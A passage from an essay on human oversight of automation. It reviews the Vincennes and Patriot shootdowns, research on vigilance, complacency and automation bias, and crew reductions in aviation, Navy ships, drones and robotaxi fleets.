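The tapes also showed that the first official account was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Crowe recommended that the main screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a seven-year research project led to changes in the Aegis displays. The Navy gave crews better information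 but left the decision with them.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that dates from the 1980s. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how automatic mode became normal.

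Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an enemy warhead, so the risk of a mistake mattered much less than the risk of letting a warhead through. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and airliners. Early studies that Hawley took part in found that its software handled ambiguous cases badly, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode.

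That changed when the Army upgraded Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away overconfident. By official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the true figure below 9 percent. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but the Army went on to shorten operators' training and staff the crews with less experienced people.

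During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The first, in late March, was a British Tornado. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to act, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire.

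Commanders then added a human check by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. The check failed because the officer had forgotten, or never knew, that a ready launcher would fire at once in automatic mode. One launcher fired, and its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F-18.

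The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, reviewed Patriot's record in the war and attributed its problems only partly to automation. The friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries often had little contact with other units that could have told them what was in the sky. The board also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

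If the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would raise about two false alarms over 41,000 flights. With nine real missiles, a crew that always believed the machine would be right nine times out of 11, or 82 percent of the time. With 900 real missiles and the same two false alarms, it would be right 99.8 percent of the time. Always trusting the same software can therefore be sensible when enemy missiles are common but deadly when they are rare. There were probably more than two false tracks in Iraq, since a reporter with the batteries described operators seeing targets that were not there.

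The automatic mode also did what the Army had bought it for. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, with eight certain successes and one probable by the board's count, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board still recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley agrees that a large missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot, but he objects that the Army left people at the console without preparing them to overrule the system. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, regardless of the procedures in the manual. Officials could still claim "positive human control" as long as somebody was sitting at the console. Later laboratory studies support his point that people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening in seconds.

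After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that a similar restriction was still in place. By the test set out at the start, a human approval step that lasted 14 years is evidence against the claim that such steps, once removed, do not return for long. The evidence is weaker than it seems because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask for approval. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the rest of the 2003 war, in which no more missiles came. What units do in a large attack would show whether the restriction holds under pressure.

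The US Army still needs more Patriot units and operators, even though the system is automated and can leave operators only a few seconds for each decision. Trevithick (2025), in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, reported that the Army planned four new battalions to relieve what it called its most stressed force.

### Did routine use make a smaller human role acceptable?

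Bode and Watts argue that the accidents are part of a wider pattern. They say that states, by using automatic air defences for decades, have come to accept a smaller human role in decisions to use force without openly debating it. They call this an emerging norm, meaning a shared sense of what is appropriate, and worry that it will undermine attempts to write human control into international law.

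Bode and Watts's evidence has two parts. The first is a catalogue of 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. It covers 11 close-range systems such as Phalanx, 11 wider-area systems such as Patriot, and six systems that defend against ballistic missiles. They compiled it from public material such as manufacturers' brochures, ministry factsheets, and think-tank and press reports. They recorded each system's upgrades and, where they could, how fast it responds and how many targets it can handle at once. In automatic mode, several of the close-range systems reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it.

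Besides Vincennes and Patriot, the case studies in the second part cover the Buk missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and the Iranian Tor-M1 system that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, killing 176. The studies found recurring problems, including crews who had too little time, did not understand the system's weaknesses or lacked a picture of surrounding air traffic.

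The study shows convincingly that automatic modes are common and that a formal power to stop a weapon may be worth little in practice. It helps explain how this happens but can't show how often, because Bode and Watts chose incidents in which crews shot down the wrong aircraft, and nobody keeps a public list of the times an operator prevented a mistake. They also acknowledge that the catalogue describes what systems can do, while the rules under which crews use them are mostly secret, and they call its entries indicative.

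The response times also need care because they measure how long the machine takes, not how long the crew has. As the time budget shows, a machine that responds in six seconds can leave an operator more time than a slower one, if the crew keeps it in a mode that waits for approval.

Of the four cases, Patriot fits the claim best, because the Army relied more on the machine and invested less in its operators. In the other three, a shortage of good information did at least as much harm. On the Vincennes, people decided to fire. In Iran, the crew had about ten seconds to decide and couldn't reach their superiors, but Bode and Watts think they were probably operating the system manually, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to match the automatic settings. How much the Buk crew left to the machine is unknown, but they seem to have been working from a single launch vehicle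 without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it.

Bode and Watts's claim about a norm is the hardest to prove. States might accept automatic defences because decades of use have made them seem normal, or simply because missiles are fast and the alternative is to be hit. They would buy the same systems in either case. The best evidence for the claim comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. In 2020 it wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to keep within meaningful human control because they aim at munitions, work within tight limits and can be overridden. If even the campaigners accept these systems, the acceptance is real. But it depends on those conditions, which failed in 2003 when Patriot fired at crewed aircraft.

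## 1983 to 2024: experiments on people who supervise machines

Hawley complained that the Army had put Patriot crews in charge of a machine without preparing them to overrule it. Lisanne Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants twenty years before the shootdowns. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work both harder and more important. The paper reports no experiment, but researchers have since tested many of its claims.

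### The tasks nobody could automate

In Bainbridge's account, designers tend to see operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. Most of these tasks involve watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while beginners kept overshooting the target and correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may handle it like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

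The operator must also know how the plant behaves. People learn this by controlling the plant and seeing the results, and they find the knowledge harder to recall if they rarely use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in immediately must act on much less information.

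Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. A plant uses a computer because it decides better than the operator, yet the operator must make sure the computer is right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." If the computer is faster and takes more into account, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's "impossible" is too strong, because a decision can be much easier to check than to make. A pilot can't calculate the most fuel-efficient route as quickly as a computer, but can see that the proposed route goes through a thunderstorm. Her point holds best where the operator has no separate way of recognising a bad result.

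Several of Bainbridge's remedies would take time or money. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. If they must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use a method and speed that people can follow, even if a more efficient method exists. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. According to the five-step argument, an organisation under pressure is likely to cut measures like these.

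Bainbridge wrote that people would always be substantially involved in automated systems, because criteria other than efficiency matter. Automating some kinds of operation might cost more than the product justified, and the public might refuse to accept high-risk systems without people in them.

The first reason is about cost, so it weakens as automation gets cheaper. The second may last longer, but a person at the console who can do very little might be enough to satisfy the public. Bainbridge may therefore have been right that people would stay, but that doesn't show whether they can still change the outcome. Her argument predicts that operators will lose ability and information, which could happen even if no control-room jobs are lost.

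At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. It also shows that operators may want to take work back from a machine, and that managers may stop them.

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, recalls that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to calls to remove operators from such systems. Strauch found 1,800 works that had cited Bainbridge by November 2016 and concluded that the problems Bainbridge described remained unsolved. Experiments are needed to show how large those problems are, since the citations only show the paper's influence.

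### Mackworth's clock

The oldest of these experiments predate Bainbridge's paper. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In *Mackworth's Clock Is Still Ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. A pointer moved the same distance around a blank dial every second, except that it skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

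Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Academies' book *Workload Transition*. A break restored performance completely, and a telephone message urging participants to try harder also sharply improved it. Telling them that skips would be more frequent while an imaginary aircraft was in a danger zone made no difference. Noyes, in a short history of this research, adds that shorter watches and feedback helped, and that amphetamines did for a while.

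Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. A 10 percent fall is a smaller loss than that claim suggests. It could still be serious for a crew looking for one submarine, but it might matter little in a factory that inspects each product twice.

People in such tests often see the signals as well as before but become less willing to report them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests they may have learned how rare the signals are. This caution is reasonable if a false alarm and a missed signal are about equally harmful, but not if missing the signal is much worse, as when it is a submarine. Perception itself seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

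The decline does not always occur. In some experiments, people watched six to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. In another, several hundred practice trials made the task almost automatic, and performance then stayed stable.

People who practise with frequent signals also do better later, even when signals have become rare. This gives some support to Ghanem's idea of planting known faults for reviewers to find. But Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

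### Machines that fail at a steady rate

Most of Mackworth's participants had only the clock to watch, but people who supervise machines usually have other work as well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, studied this situation in two experiments with 40 people. In four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulator, participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any faults the program missed.

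An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The program always caught 14 of them for some participants and always caught nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block.

After the fourth block, the people whose program varied found more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those with a constant program still missed most of them. In the 1993 experiments, the difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

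Among people with a constant program, it made no significant difference whether the program caught 14 of the 16 faults or nine. People can evidently become complacent about a machine without a good record, since those with the weaker program relaxed even though it missed seven faults. Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted that people would form an early opinion of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop examining it.

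An attentive supervisor can make up for a worse machine. If a program catches 87.5 percent of faults and its supervisor catches a third of the faults it misses, together they catch about 92 percent. A program that averages 72 percent, with a supervisor who catches 80 percent of the rest, reaches 94 percent. But if the first program improves to 99 percent, it and its inattentive supervisor catch 99.3 percent. Once a machine is good enough, the supervisor's attention adds little to the average result, which makes the supervisor easier to remove.

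When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. The problem therefore depends on divided attention as well as trust. An employer who automates one of an operator's tasks and replaces it with two others, as Woods's law predicts, creates the conditions in which people stop checking.

### Missed events and wrong advice

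A machine can mislead its operator by failing to warn of a problem or by recommending the wrong action. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the figures.

The researchers had 80 students track a moving target on a desktop flight simulator, watch gauges, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. The eight trials lasted a little more than eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid missed six of these and gave wrong advice on another six.

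| Average results | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not report | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Followed wrong advice, of 6 occasions | 3.9 | No advice to follow |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' performance overall but made it much worse when the aid failed. The students followed about two-thirds of its wrong advice, even though an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Only one student followed none of it. The aid also didn't make the work feel easier or improve tracking, so the students do not seem to have made good use of any attention it saved them.

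Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the experiment as a reason for concern about modern cockpits. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The aid was worthwhile if all mistakes were equally serious, but students were better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one. In aviation, mistakes on unusual events may well be the most serious.

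On average, the students thought the aid was about 82 percent reliable, when the true figure was 94 percent, so their errors may not have come from trusting it too much. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for such errors because it suggests a single cause, when several mechanisms can produce them. For example, a student may have doubted the aid but still waited for its prompts before looking at a gauge, in which case telling the student to trust it less might not help.

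A 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that experts also make these errors, that working in a team does not remove them, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This suggests that organisations cannot rely on reminding operators to stay alert after an accident.

Knowing more about the technology might still help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

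People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more dependent on an AI system.

That is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. Their participants were members of the public making isolated choices in a survey. The results are better evidence of how people first react to AI advice than of how a trained crew behaves after months with the same system.

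### Does more automation make failures worse?

The students in Skitka's experiment could always see the correct instruments, but an operator who has to take over from a failed machine may first need to work out what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. They varied how much control the person kept, from working without the system to leaving the decisions to it.

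When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. People who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of the loss was the change from making decisions to watching the system make them, because people take in less when they only observe.

A machine can also hide a problem by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned of this danger and recommended that automatic systems fail in an obvious way.

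Kaber and Endsley criticised designers for automating as much as the computer can handle, a practice they traced to a wish to cut costs by employing fewer operators. They proposed intermediate levels of automation, in which the person and the computer share the work. To test this, they had 30 students remove coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen, under ten different divisions of labour. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of these, the automation cut out three times, leaving the student in full control for a minute each time.

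Students dealt with the most boxes when they planned the strategy themselves and the computer carried it out, either with them or alone. They did worse when the computer also helped with the planning. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the 1999 paper on this kind of task, also reports that automating the execution helped only while the automation worked. After a failure, people who had not carried out the actions themselves recovered less well.

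The evidence behind these comparisons is thin. Thirty students each had two failure trials, for a total of 60, or about six for each of the ten levels. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* noted that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation, and that those studies had mixed results.

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more at any stage of a task or takes over later stages, such as deciding and acting. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it worsened operators' situation awareness and their performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once a machine went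 from analysing information to selecting an action.

This pattern holds on average, but there are exceptions. In the 1999 experiment, people had better situation awareness when the computer made the choice. But if the general pattern is right, an organisation that judges a machine by its performance on normal days will tend to automate too much. Suppose further automation gains a plant $1,000 on every normal day but adds $500,000 to the cost of a failure that occurs once a year on average. In a typical year, the plant gains $364,000 and loses $500,000. Its managers still see an improvement on 364 days out of 365, and if the failure comes late, they may see only improvement for years.

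Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed that the pattern applies to real workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they looked for it among professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear power plant and did not find it. They questioned whether designers should rely on a rule derived mostly from simple laboratory tasks.

Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues published a reply the same year. They accepted that the study had not found the expected effect but denied that it had properly tested what happens when automation fails. The objection matters because the trade-off concerns failures that surprise the operator. A crew that expects trouble, or can handle the fault with a familiar procedure, may do well with any degree of automation.

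Both sides have a reasonable case. Simulator studies with professional crews are usually small, so they can miss an effect of moderate size. But students watching coloured boxes lack a nuclear crew's colleagues, alarms, written procedures and years of training. The trade-off is fairly well supported for people doing unfamiliar tasks for an hour or two. For experienced crews the question is still open, and to answer it a plant would have to test its own operators with unexpected failures.

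### Losses over years

Apart from the dispute over professional crews, these experiments show effects that appear within an hour or two. Some disappear just as quickly. Mackworth's participants recovered after a half-hour break. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people alternated between ten-minute periods with and without automation and showed no lasting drop in performance when they returned to manual control. Breaks and shorter shifts may be enough to counter such effects, but they can't restore a skill lost over several years.

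The classic evidence on forgetting comes from pilots who stopped flying altogether. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. They still scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, but had become significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and doing mental calculations.

Airline pilots keep working, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing in a full simulator, with different amounts of automation. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way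 to steer, turned off.

The pilots' manual flying was mostly sound. During the arrival and approach, they did not do significantly worse by hand than with the autopilot. During the aborted landing, the flight director seemed to make their flying worse. Pilots who followed it by hand strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with two of 32 when they flew without it.

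The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. None of the 16 said they ever practised this, and only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Nearly all could still operate the radio navigation equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

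The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally warns the crew. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but only nine of the 16 correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed down enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

These results only partly support Bainbridge, who expected both manual skill and knowledge of the process to fade. These pilots' manual skill had held up fairly well, so an airline that tests only how smoothly its pilots fly by hand could miss the more serious weakness.

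Casner and colleagues thought the pilots' attention might explain the difference, so they asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts had wandered from the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Pilots who follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills better, but weaker navigators may also find it harder to follow.

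The study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they had not taken the same tests before they spent years with automation. Some may never have been good at diagnosing failed instruments. Three of the 16 did not report much training in it, and those who said they practised it at their airline did no better than the others. A later study of doctors performing colonoscopies had the results needed to measure a loss, from both before and after the machine arrived.

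All 16 pilots had also trained thoroughly in flying by hand before automation took over most of the work. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring results on manual flying might not hold if airlines cut back that training. Their study measured how well experienced pilots had kept a skill that the next generation might never learn. Bainbridge had raised the same concern about later generations of operators, and it now applies to programmers who start their careers with AI coding agents.

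## 1980s to 2026: crews that were cut and crews that grew back

Automation made possible the two-pilot cockpit in which Casner and colleagues tested Boeing 747 crews. On some long ocean flights in the late 1940s, five people worked on the flight deck: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. The radio operator, who used Morse code, became unnecessary once pilots could use voice radio themselves. Inertial navigation, which calculates position by measuring the aircraft's movements, replaced most navigators around 1970. Flight engineers, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems, remained until computers could monitor these and show the pilots how to handle a fault.

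The American pilots' union fought the removal of the flight engineer. In 1981 a presidential task force sided with the manufacturers, concluding that two pilots could fly the new airliners safely without a third crew member. The Boeing 767 entered service with two pilots in 1982. The 747-400 followed in 1989, although earlier 747s had needed three people.

Airlines have not brought flight engineers back. Accident rates fell over the same decades, so smaller crews did not prevent flying from becoming safer, though engines, aircraft and training also improved. The cut still seems to have had a drawback, since the pilots Casner studied had trouble navigating without the computer.

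### Why the second pilot is harder to remove

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied two ways of flying with only one pilot at the controls. In the first, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, which could let airlines carry fewer relief pilots on long flights. In the second, one pilot would fly the whole trip. EASA required both to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

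In 2025 the agency concluded that, with present cockpits, researchers could not sufficiently show that even the first proposal was equally safe. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated without anyone noticing, and a colleague woken in an emergency would be groggy. Nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's actions, and toilet breaks would be a problem.

EASA's rulemaking now focuses on better equipment for cockpits that keep two pilots. The agency will consider smaller crews only if that equipment proves beneficial there. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) called this a pause, which seems right because EASA left the idea open for the longer term.

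A machine could take over the navigator's task, but part of the second pilot's value is in being another person. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in a million. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so with one pilot on each, about 40 flights a year would have nobody able to fly. With two pilots whose illnesses are unrelated, the chance of losing both is one in a trillion, or about one flight in 25,000 years. Real illnesses are sometimes related (pilots can eat the same bad meal), but even if the risk were much higher than this, losing both pilots would still be far rarer than losing one. To provide the same protection, a machine would have to land the aircraft reliably by itself, and an airline with such a machine might question whether it needs the first pilot either.

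### Ships with fewer sailors

In 2001 the US Navy began reducing crews on its surface ships under a programme called "optimal manning", before it had established that the sailors' work no longer needed doing. By 2010 it had concluded that the cuts had harmed the ships' readiness, and it began putting sailors back.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in *Navy Force Structure* (2017). Smaller crews had lowered personnel costs for most types of ship, but higher maintenance costs cancelled out the saving, and the backlog of repairs grew. Navy officials partly blamed the smaller crews, along with longer deployments. GAO did not separate these causes, so its figures don't show how much of the extra maintenance came from having fewer sailors.

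The audit also found that the Navy used an outdated standard working week to decide how many sailors it needed, and was not required to measure their work in port. The standard may have overstated the time sailors had for productive work. GAO official John Pendleton later said in an interview that, according to the Navy's own study, sailors were on duty 108 hours a week. That leaves about eight and a half hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else.

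While the Navy was cutting existing crews, it was also designing new ships to run with very small ones. The boldest examples were the Littoral Combat Ship, meant for shallow coastal waters, and the Zumwalt destroyer. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) had already found that the Navy's efforts to set crew-size goals varied considerably between ship programmes.

| Ship | Small crew | Later crew |
|---|---|---|
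| Littoral Combat Ship, core crew | 40 | 50 |
| Littoral Combat Ship, core and mission crews | 50 plus a separate mission crew | About 70 in one crew |
| Zumwalt destroyer, including helicopter staff | 95 (goal in the 1990s), then about 142 | About 175 |
| Arleigh Burke destroyer | Requirement before the new working week | 32 more, or about 10 percent |
| San Antonio amphibious ship | Requirement before the new working week | 23 more, or about 6 percent |

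The Littoral Combat Ship's core crew grew from its original 40, but not to 70, a total that includes the sailors who ran mission equipment such as minehunting gear and had always been additional to the 40. A 2012 Navy study found the 40 sailors overworked in port and exhausted at sea, according to MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews*. Vice Admiral Tom Copeman, who then led the surface force, said the ship's designers had meant its automation to remove work, but suggested that not all of it was working as intended on the first ship.

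With so few sailors aboard, the Navy relied on contractors who flew out to repair the ships. Sailors had to escort them for security and safety, which used up some of the time the arrangement saved. Each sailor also held several jobs (an engine mechanic might also manage hazardous materials), so a vacancy was hard to fill.

After a series of engine failures, the Navy decided in 2016 to move much of the maintenance to its own people. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) reports that the Navy had not acquired some of the technical data it needed to service the engines, steering and radar, because it had expected the manufacturers to do that work indefinitely. Its offices also disagreed about how many maintenance teams to create. These difficulties illustrate step four of the argument, in which going back becomes hard, though the Navy had come to depend on contractors as much as on machines.

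The estimated cost of operating and supporting 35 of the ships for 25 years rose from $38 billion in 2011 to over $60 billion by the end of 2018, in constant dollars. The original estimates had left out many risks, so crew size explains only part of the increase.

The Zumwalt's crew is nearly twice the original goal but still much smaller than the crew of more than 300 on an Arleigh Burke, a lighter ship. Most of the cut in crew size has lasted, but the Navy built only three Zumwalts, so they are weak evidence of what a whole fleet could do.

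#### After the collisions of 2017

In the summer of 2017, the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, killing 17 sailors in total. According to a later GAO audit, the Navy found that overwork, fatigue and poor training had contributed. The Navy then studied how sailors spent their time, and in 2019 it changed the standard working week and began to count work in port. These changes led to the larger crew requirements for the Arleigh Burke and San Antonio classes in the table.

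The Navy has reversed its crew cuts more firmly in its requirements than in the number of sailors it assigns to ships. In 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had historically assigned fewer sailors than its ships needed to operate safely, and that its data on how well crews matched their jobs were unreliable, according to WorldPorts' *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*.

Even successful automation may leave a ship's crew the same size. Daniel Vardiman, a US Navy fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the five-inch gun, which needed 15 to 27 sailors on a Second World War destroyer and needs six today. A Fletcher-class destroyer had a crew of 329 during the war, and an Arleigh Burke destroyer still has 300 to 400. The Navy assigned the sailors it saved to missile defence, submarine hunting and cruise missiles, much as Woods's law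 of stretched systems would predict.

Vardiman also claims that savings in manpower will never materialise, because militaries always want new capabilities. His two examples, the gun and the Predator drone, can't support a claim about every case, and the Zumwalt is a counterexample. But the two examples do show why cutting operators at one workstation is poor evidence about the size of the whole crew.

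### The staff behind an aircraft with no crew

The Predator, which the US military introduced in the 1990s, and its larger successor, the Reaper, have nobody on board. In 2011 the US Air Force said it needed 168 people to keep one Predator in the air around the clock, and about 180 for a Reaper.

Very few of them fly the aircraft. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat occupied all the time takes just over four people each working 40 hours. The pilot's and camera operator's seats therefore need eight or nine of the staff, or perhaps ten with leave and training. The rest launch and land the aircraft from a base near the fighting, repair it, maintain the satellite link, plan missions, and watch and analyse the video.

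The Predator figure shows that taking the pilot out of the aircraft removed very little of the work. Writers sometimes compare these figures with the fewer than 100 people needed for an F-16 fighter mission, but that mission lasts a few hours, while the Predator figure covers 24 hours a day. A fighter squadron would need many more people to keep an aircraft over one place all week.

The staff then multiplied as demand for patrols grew. The Air Force went from a handful of continuous patrols in 2004 to about 60 a decade later, and at 180 people each, 60 patrols need 10,800 people. Vardiman points out that the Predator mostly filled a gap rather than replacing an existing aircraft. The high-flying U-2 spy plane stayed in service alongside it. At the Defense Department's reimbursement rates, an hour of flight costs $737 for a Reaper and $22,397 for a U-2. But commanders ask for more flying hours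 when they are cheaper, and someone, or eventually some program, has to watch each extra hour of video.

Ferguson (2025) argues more broadly in *Ghost in the Machine* that uncrewed war will still need large numbers of people. In a war for survival between equally advanced countries, he argues, each side escalates until only masses of soldiers can decide the outcome. Machines also don't remove human targets, because if an enemy can't reach a drone's operator, then maintenance crews, factory workers and civilians become more attractive targets.

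His best evidence is the record of earlier forecasts. In 2014 an American general suggested that robots could replace a quarter of US combat soldiers by 2030. In 2017 a British analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023 and still needed soldiers to hold ground, as well as crews for its drone units.

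Ferguson also shows that armies can shrink before anyone has shown that machines can replace soldiers. The British Army fell from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950, and the Royal Air Force lost 41 percent of its people. These cuts do not prove that drones displaced anyone, since armed forces have also had trouble recruiting, in the United States for example. Ferguson argues from history and does not estimate how many people a given force of drones requires. He argues persuasively against the idea of a war without people, but leaves open whether people will direct the weapons or mainly supply, repair and suffer from them.

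### Robotaxis and remote assistants

A robotaxi service also has hidden staff, on a smaller scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that in February the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put the fleet at 3,500 by June, so the ratio has probably changed.

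Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 294 people at 40 hours a week, which is closer to one employee for every ten cars. Differences like this between the number on duty and the number employed may explain why published ratios vary so much. Goldman Sachs estimated six vehicles for each remote worker across the industry and expected 26 by 2035 (quoted in Wong, *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*). Human Progress (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, and that the Chinese company Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025.

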